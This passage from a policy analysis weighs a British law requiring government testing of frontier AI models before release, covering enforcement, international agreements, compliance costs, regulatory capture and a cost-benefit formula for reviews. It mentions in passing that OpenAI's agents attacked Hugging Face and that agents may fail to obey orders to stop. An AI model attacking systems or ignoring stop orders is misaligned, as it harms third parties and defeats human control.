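These figures give ministers little reason for comfort or alarm about compulsory testing, because neither the EU nor Britain required a government test before release during those eight years. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo notes the researchers' warning that enforcement might create barriers later. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute reports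 that one of the researchers, John Lidiard, advised policymakers to consider delays when designing AI rules.

A testing duty would be easier for developers to plan around than data protection law. A developer that has trained a model on personal data cannot easily remove the data, and may wait years to learn whether a regulator objects. A 30-day test has a known end, so the company can plan a worldwide launch around it. But the duty would apply to the very models that have so far reached Britain on time, and any company that didn't plan ahead would be legally required to launch late here.

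Some rough arithmetic shows what is at stake for a developer. Suppose it earns £1 billion a year from British customers and a test holds up its new model by 30 days:

£1 billion × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ £82 million

That is the most revenue the delay could cost, and the actual loss would be far smaller because most customers would keep paying for the older model. Leaving Britain would cost the full £1 billion every year. On these figures, a company that cared only about British revenue would accept the test.

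However, a developer that gives way to Britain may face similar demands from thirty other governments, each with its own test. Instead of leaving, it could keep selling last year's model in Britain and withhold only the newest, which would cost it much less and would hurt British users in just the way Reynolds fears. Partial withholding is the realistic version of his warning, and it becomes more likely if the test is long, duplicates work done elsewhere or exposes commercial secrets.

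### Would AISI lose its early access?

Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. The loss would be serious. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, and the government would want to know that before criminals do.

AISI has already lost access to models once, without any British law prompting it. The White House's request to developers in September 2026 came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and Stan reports that it was meant to ensure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. Access returned in October after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

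Supporters of a law can cite this episode as evidence that staying voluntary did not protect AISI. Opponents can reply that Britain evidently needs Washington's goodwill, and that a law binding American companies is likely to lose it. President Trump had threatened the EU over a fine for Google only two months earlier. The opponents' argument seems the more serious one for ministers, but it means the main threat to AISI's access is the American government. GovAI's researchers similarly concluded that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to Europeans' access to the models themselves than regulation is.

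The White House said it wanted American agencies to test first, which does not conflict with a British test before a British launch. An Act could let AISI's testing period start after an American review ends, or run alongside it if the US government agrees. The Act would then require an American developer to disobey its own government only if that government forbade British testing altogether. Parliament could allow ministers to suspend the testing duty in that case, but they would have to tell Parliament when they did so.

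Developers also benefit from working with AISI, because its specialists find faults before customers do. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would make AISI's expertise available to other countries. It also said the Budget had put another £500 million into frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. If several governments came to accept AISI's test results, a developer that refused AISI access to its models would have to satisfy each government separately.

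### Enforcing British rules against foreign companies

British regulators have a poor record of enforcing rules against foreign companies with no business in the UK. In 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million for collecting images of people in Britain from the internet. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the commissioner lacked jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that decision only in October 2025. The same month, Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. American courts traditionally do not enforce other countries' fines.

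Frontier developers are more exposed because they have British customers, offices and contracts. Conditions on sale put pressure on developers through those customers. The Act would forbid a developer to supply a covered model commercially in Britain until it had given AISI access. Most of the pressure would come through large buyers. A bank's lawyers, for example, would not let the bank run its fraud checks on a model that nobody could lawfully sell.

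Without a new Act, ministers could tell departments to buy AI only from developers that had given AISI proper access before release. AI is a small part of the roughly £400 billion that public bodies in Britain spend each year on goods, services and building work, but government contracts can also help developers attract other customers. The condition would not bind a company that didn't want government business, and it would have to cover models sold through resellers, because departments often buy AI as part of another firm's software. Developers might also doubt that officials would refuse to buy the best model, because the state plans to use frontier AI to defend its own networks.

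Ministers have asked Parliament for a much stronger way to influence suppliers. Amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, published in August 2026, would let a senior minister order companies in sectors such as energy, health and data centres to stop buying from a particular vendor on national security grounds. Companies could also have to disable or remove products they already use. The amendments adapt the powers Britain used to restrict Huawei equipment in its 5G networks (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*).

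This proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain has no leverage over foreign technology firms. But the power would work badly as a penalty for missing a safety test, because ministers would not have to name the vendor in public or send it a copy of the order, and a developer cannot correct a fault that nobody has told it about.

A regulator has someone to deal with when a foreign developer has offices and staff in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom hold related companies in a group jointly liable for a breach, and makes it a crime for a named senior manager to fail to take reasonable steps to ensure that the company answers Ofcom's demands for information. Parliament could copy both rules for AI. They would work best against Google DeepMind, because it is run from London.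 Sales staff in a small London office may have no access to safety records in San Francisco, and it would be unfair to prosecute them for a decision they couldn't influence. A company could also respond by moving research jobs out of Britain, which ministers would be keen to avoid.

Joint liability would make fines easier to collect, because the regulator could take the money from a British subsidiary. But it could collect only what the subsidiary had, and a group can keep its British assets small. The threat of losing British sales would deter the largest developers more than the fine. None of these measures would have much effect on a company that publishes its model weights in China and employs nobody in Britain.

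### What the international plans bind anyone to

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want to agree common safeguards with other countries before they introduce a dedicated British law, and hope to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to do so. Business Quarter later reported that Andy Burnham has kept open the possibility of acting at home before the talks finish.

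| Initiative | Position in early December 2026 | What it binds anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Global convention on AI safety | A Commons committee is collecting evidence | Nothing, as states have agreed no text |
| Manchester Compact | Britain hopes the G20 will agree it in 2027 | Nothing yet, and probably only a political promise later |
| Dumfries House Principles | Several American developers have signed | Public promises with no legal penalty |
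| US-China talks | The leaders have met and announced a dialogue | No duties on developers |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | A summit in Barbados issued it in November | Nothing |

A global convention on AI safety and security could have the broadest binding effect. Alongside its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a call for evidence on how Britain could help secure one in 2027. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but in Britain it does not bind companies until Parliament passes a law to implement it. A successful convention would therefore lead to the kind of Act that Reynolds has rejected.

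Treaties also tend to get vaguer as more states join. Britain, the United States and the EU all signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy in September 2024. It lets each country choose how to deal with risks from private companies and whether to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. A frontier safety treaty with the same freedoms would be easy to sign but would do little to change how AI laboratories work.

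Burnham wants the G20 to adopt an agreement he calls the Manchester Compact, which would build on the four principles he gave MPs on 30 November. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands the presidency to Britain. Those standards matter more than the principles because every G20 government can support "human control", while a test for whether an agent obeys an order to stop would give negotiators something specific to accept or refuse.

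The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations. It adopted AI principles in 2019, and no developer has faced a penalty for ignoring them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead through its G20 presidency but needs the support of the United States and China. In October, Butcher described the British and American governments as plainly divided over how tightly to regulate AI. President Trump had presided over the signing of an accord on superintelligence that left developers to regulate themselves.

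Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

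The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks. A spoken understanding can still be valuable, especially if officials use the incident channel during a crisis. But it does not give a British regulator the right to see a model, and neither leader has offered Britain a part in the talks.

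At the Barbados summit, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged countries to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Bridgetown Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips. Poorer countries may reasonably expect similar help in return for supporting a British compact on safety, so Burnham will need to offer them more than test standards.

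### Developers' calls to slow down together

Some of the pressure for common rules comes from inside the industry. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that people in the laboratories had said "intervention is needed" and were worried about the speed of development. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed common limits on frontier models, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December about how to measure models for that purpose. Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, said on the same BBC programme as Reynolds that AI training should pause.

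These calls make it less likely that the leading developers would boycott a country merely for regulating them. They are weaker evidence that developers would welcome a rule from Britain alone, because a company may want a limit that also holds back its rivals, and a duty that delays only British sales wouldn't.

Companies would also take a legal risk by agreeing among themselves to slow development. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it lists limits on technical development as an example. American antitrust law raises similar problems. The British prohibition does not apply to agreements that companies make to comply with a legal requirement, so a statute could permit coordination that a voluntary pledge might not. The statute could protect companies only under British law, and they would still need protection in the United States.

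A pacing agreement also needs inspection, since each company would suspect the others of continuing in secret. American developers would also be reluctant to pause if they thought a foreign state could steal their best model and keep developing it. Butcher recounts that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop "an adversarial country from stealing the models". Any such agreement would therefore have to improve the protection of model weights early on. Britain could require this of Google DeepMind without waiting for other countries.

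### A law that takes effect when partners act

Parliament could pass a testing duty now and delay its start until other countries adopted matching rules. British Acts often let ministers choose when a provision begins, but this Act would set a condition for the start date. The duty would apply, say, six months after ministers or an independent regulator certified that enough partner countries had an equivalent one.

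This would weaken the case for withholding models. The EU and Britain together have about 520 million people, and a developer that might keep its newest model out of Britain alone would be much more reluctant to give up both markets. If the partners also recognised one another's results, a developer could satisfy them all with a single set of tests. British negotiators could go to the G20 with a completed text and a commitment Parliament had already approved.

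If a British law is to start only once other countries adopt an equivalent duty, the choice of countries determines whether it ever starts. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China are among those that have not, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. A British law that waited for both countries would let either one block it. A safer condition would be an equivalent duty in the EU, or in any three countries from a list that included Canada, Japan and South Korea.

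The British Act would also need to define "equivalent". The EU's evaluation rules do not provide for a government test before every release. If the Act treated those rules as equivalent, the condition would already be met, but if it required identical government testing, it might be years before any country qualified.

The closest precedent is the global minimum tax. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% wherever they operated, and the G20 endorsed the plan. Each country then had to pass its own law, and Britain's took effect at the end of 2023. A backstop let participating countries collect the missing tax when a company's home country did not. The United States threatened to retaliate, and in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from parts of the system. Matching national laws can subject foreign companies to common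 rules, but a powerful enough home government may still win them an exemption.

Ministers might also never bring the law into force. Parliament passed an Act in 1928 to fix the date of Easter, and no government has brought it into force. To guard against this, the testing duty could begin on 1 January 2029, whatever other countries had done, unless both Houses voted to postpone it. Developers would have two years to prepare, and partner countries would know that Britain would not wait indefinitely.

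Britain need not wait for partners before requiring developers to report incidents and hand over safety documents, but sharing what it learned from them would take more work. Telecompaper reports that the government wants to restrict international information sharing under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan and South Korea are not included, so ministers would need a separate arrangement before AISI could give either country a report containing information covered by the restriction.

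## Effects on cost, innovation and competition

Jonathan Reynolds's fear of losing new models is part of a wider objection that safety rules do a country more harm by reducing innovation than they prevent. Developers may have to pay for extra staff and paperwork, release models later or leave out features. Investors may put their money elsewhere, and new companies may find it harder to start. Most published estimates cover only spending on staff and paperwork, which is probably the smallest of these effects.

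### Staff and paperwork

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate for frontier models. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five more full-time staff, paid at San Francisco rates, for at least three months to evaluate each model. It then added the cost of outside evaluators, technical documentation and a quality management system.

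| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These figures are old, and the price of outside tests was partly a guess because academics and non-profits did most of that work in 2023. But even if the true cost for the largest model were ten times higher, it would be only about 0.7% of the investment.

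Developers' spending has also grown. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about €1.4 million every 20 minutes.

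Rinehart (2025), a critic of New York's RAISE Act, also arrived at a low estimate. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart used several language models to estimate how much work an early, tougher version of the bill would create for a developer. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. If lawyers did all the work at $101 an hour, the wage economists used in a study for California, the first year would cost at most about $280,000. Outside lawyers would charge several times that. Language models' estimates are weak evidence, but Rinehart probably didn't choose the method to produce a low figure, since the paper argues that the bill is a burden.

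Official estimates are not much more reliable. The US Commerce Department expected a proposed reporting rule for advanced models to take 5,000 hours a year in total, across no more than 15 companies. That is 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three industry groups told the department its total was far too low. In 2018 Congress's auditors found that agencies had greatly overestimated some paperwork burdens and greatly underestimated others.

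Some companies already do part of the work that regulation would require. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares the safety measures in a draft of the EU's Code with the existing policies of more than a dozen companies. A company that already tests for biological risk and documents the results would pay only for any further work the law requires.

Complying with several similar laws can still cost more than complying with one. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that developers did not yet face the large extra burden that opponents of state laws had predicted, because New York had copied so much from California. But the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law another unique state standard, citing its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

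Governments have to pay for enforcement too. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for a July 2025 draft of S.B. 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That would not pay for a testing institute like AISI, which has a budget of £80 million.

Rules on how businesses use AI cost far more in total because they cover so many organisations. A study for California estimated that the state's rules on automated decisions would cost $835 million in the first year. Up to 52,326 businesses might have had to comply.

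The European Commission's estimate that the Digital Omnibus could save up to €429.5 million a year also mostly concerns ordinary businesses. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, more than half of the saving came from dropping a duty to train staff in AI, and nearly all the rest from postponing the rules on high-risk uses. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of regulating frontier models. It is more relevant as a warning about what the much broader bill that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants could cost.

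### Delay and missing features

Delay can cost a developer far more than paperwork. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $185 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise sales by 10%, and a review holds it back everywhere for 30 days:

$185 million × 10% × 30 ≈ $555 million

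This is hundreds of times The Future Society's estimate for compliance. If the review delayed only British sales, and Britain accounted for 5% of the company's revenue, the loss would be about $28 million. The 10% and 5% are invented, and customers might buy the model a month later, so the real loss could be smaller. But a government that wants to keep costs down should worry much more about how long a review takes than about paperwork.

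The EU Act, S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act do not make developers wait for approval before release, so they provide no direct evidence of how much delay an approval requirement would cause. China's reviews reportedly took months, though they mostly examined political content.

The cost of features that never appear is harder to estimate, because companies rarely announce what they decided not to build. In June 2024, Apple did announce that it would withhold its new AI tools and two other features from EU customers because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The AI tools reached iPhones in the EU the following spring. GovAI's study of delayed releases also found that most regulatory delays involved laws other than the AI Act.

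A frontier law could remove useful features from models. A developer that tightens its biology filter to satisfy a regulator will also block some honest researchers, and none of the compliance estimates include the research this prevents. Access schemes for vetted users reduce this loss, but a small university laboratory may struggle to pass the vetting.

### Investment and new developers

There is no good estimate of how much investment a frontier safety law drives away. Niestadt cites scholars who fear that the EU Act will slow innovation and others who think its legal clarity will encourage it, but neither group has measured an effect on investment in frontier models. S.B. 53 has applied since January 2026, and San Francisco-based Anthropic is still increasing its spending on computing about fourfold a year. This suggests that a light disclosure law doesn't deter investors much, but it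 is weak evidence about the effect of a law that could stop a release.

The best evidence of harm comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018 and applies to companies of every size. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that European technology start-ups raised less venture capital relative to American ones after that. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left after the law took effect, while the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but these studies are still a good reason not to impose frontier duties on small firms.

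Developers' incentive to leave a country also depends on whether its law applies to models sold there or models trained there. The EU Act covers models sold in the EU, so a developer cannot escape it by moving its laboratory from Paris to Texas. A British law based on sales would likewise give companies little reason to leave, but a licence for training runs in Britain would give Google DeepMind a reason to train elsewhere.

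The cost of training already keeps most companies out of frontier development. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Compliance adds little to that, though it takes a larger share of smaller challengers' budgets. In The Future Society's figures, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the compliance cost by about 70%, because much of the documentation is the same for any model. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, so a €1.4 million compliance bill would be a little over 1% of that, compared with about 0.03% of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

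### Do large companies want regulation?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that this could happen in AI policy, either through lobbying or because officials lacked technical knowledge and relied on a few companies for it. The committee wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of its AI policy.

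If the leading developers were using safety rules to keep out competitors, they would probably support expensive ones. OpenAI advocated one such rule, licensing, in 2023 but had turned against it by 2025. Since then the industry has mostly fought the more demanding proposals. CSIS reports that a duty to use outside evaluators met "fierce opposition" in New York before legislators removed it from the RAISE Act. The July 2025 draft of S.B. 53 required yearly independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Business groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and the enacted law requires no audits and caps penalties at $1 million.

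Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed S.B. 53 in September 2025, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one (Anthropic (2025)). The endorsement may have been sincere, but it also suited Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law cost it little and bound competitors that had promised less.

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta helped found, campaigned against the RAISE Act on behalf of open-source developers, start-ups and researchers. It objected that the bill would cover anyone who spent more than $5 million on computing for a frontier model or a model distilled from one. The objection was fair, because that rule could have reached quite small companies. The final law doesn't contain the rule.

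CSIS found that the most burdensome bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. This suggests that lobbying is more likely to produce weak rules than rules that shut out newcomers.

Laws usually protect small firms by exempting those below a threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) confirms that neither California's law nor New York's is meant to apply to small developers. This is a strong argument against the claim that disclosure laws crush start-ups. The argument is weaker for a company just above the threshold, which would have the same duties as Google with far fewer staff. A slow review would hurt such a company most if it needed revenue from its next model to survive. The regulator could give it more help with the paperwork without lowering the safety standard.

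Officials would still rely on large firms for expertise if small ones were exempt. AISI already depends on developers for access and advice, even without a statute. Disclosing meetings with companies, paying enough to hire independent specialists and limiting how soon staff can move to a developer would help with or without a statute.

### Does regulation build trust?

Supporters of a law often argue that it would pay for itself by encouraging people to use AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but that the country will not get the full benefit unless people trust the technology.

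The £400 billion is a projection of what AI might add to the economy, not what regulation would add. The committee based it on estimates by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Compounded over ten years in an economy of about £2.9 trillion, the top of that range gives £400 billion and the bottom about £120 billion. Attributing any of this gain to a frontier law would require knowing how much AI adoption depends on trust and how much the law would increase that trust.

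The evidence for both claims is thin. Polls show that the public wants AI regulation, but people who want it can still use chatbots every day without it. Niestadt cites researchers who argue that the EU Act could increase public trust, which is a reasonable prediction rather than a measured effect. Ministers can also draw opposite conclusions from low adoption. Japan's government responded to it by choosing a law without penalties.

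Regulation is more likely to increase adoption among large organisations than among the public. A hospital's managers cannot test a frontier model themselves, so a credible independent report might persuade them to buy one sooner. The committee also thinks Britain could export AI assurance, the business of testing and certifying systems. A law could create demand for that work, though firms that sell certificates would gain even if the certificates did little for safety.

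A bad accident could reduce adoption far more than any ordinary law would raise it. This is the strongest argument that regulation increases adoption by building trust, but it depends on the law preventing the accident. If people trust a certificate that is weak evidence of safety, they may use a dangerous model with less care.

### Legislating too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that the effects of any new technology are hard to predict while it is still easy to control. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. This problem is an older version of the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe for AI.

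The EU's AI Act shows what can go wrong when legislators act early. The Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The technical standards for high-risk uses weren't ready in time, which was one of the main reasons the EU postponed the rules for those uses. Companies had already spent money preparing for the original deadline.

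Britain has long waited to regulate AI. In 2016, according to Ritchie and colleagues, the Commons science committee decided that further study should come before regulation. In 2018 a Lords committee found that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Both judgements were defensible given the systems of the time. But there will always be more to study, so a government that waits for evidence should say what evidence would persuade it to act. Ministers have not done so, even after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

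Parliament can limit the harm from an early mistake by making the law easy to change, for example with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date unless Parliament renews it. The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014, which Parliament passed in less than a week, was due to expire at the end of 2016. Ministers therefore had to bring forward a full replacement, which MPs and peers could examine properly. However, a safety rule could lapse because Parliament is busy, or companies might delay spending on compliance in the hope that the rule will lapse.

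A review date is gentler because the law stays in force during the review. California's yearly review of S.B. 53 must consider international and federal standards and the views of those affected (McGuireWoods, 2025).

If the Act gives ministers or a regulator power to update the rules, they can respond faster, but they can also loosen the rules after informal lobbying by a developer or a foreign government.

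Parliament could let a law's compute thresholds and testing requirements expire after three years, because they are the parts most likely to be wrong. The duty to report serious incidents and the power to demand documents depend much less on how models work, so there is little reason to make them temporary.

### When a review pays for itself

A simple calculation shows why reasonable people disagree about reviews before release. Suppose a review holds a model back for D days, each day of delay costs society V, and the review lowers the chance of a loss H. The review pays for itself if it lowers that chance by more than:

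D × V ÷ H

With invented figures of 30 days, £5 million a day and a loss of £50 billion:

30 × £5 million ÷ £50 billion = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points

The review is worthwhile if it prevents at least one such loss for every 333 models reviewed. Changing one figure at a time gives very different results.

| Change to the example | Reduction in the chance of loss needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 percentage points |
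| The review takes 10 days | 0.1 |
| Each day of delay costs £50 million | 3 |
| The loss is £1 billion | 15 |
| The loss is £1 trillion | 0.015 |

People who expect AI to bring quick medical advances will choose a high value for V, while those who fear a pandemic made with AI's help will choose a high value for H. Experts can roughly estimate the cost of a month's delay, but their estimates of the worst loss a model could cause may differ by a factor of a thousand, and they have no accident records that could settle the disagreement.

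The quality of the review matters as much as the size of the danger. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a £50 billion loss. A review that would find and correct the problem half the time lowers that chance by 0.5 percentage points, which is enough to make it worthwhile, but a review that would succeed one time in five lowers it by only 0.2 points, which is not enough.

Britain's limited power over how the model is used abroad lowers the benefit further. If the review only keeps the model off the British market, and four-fifths of the danger to Britain comes from its use abroad, even the better review lowers the chance by just 0.1 points. The better review would pass the test if the developer corrected the fault everywhere, or if other countries held the model back too.

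Duties that don't delay a release can justify their cost with a much smaller reduction in risk. If a reporting duty costs £1.5 million per model, it needs to lower the chance of the same loss by only 0.003 percentage points, or about one in 33,000. Someone who thinks a month-long review isn't worth the delay could still support that duty.
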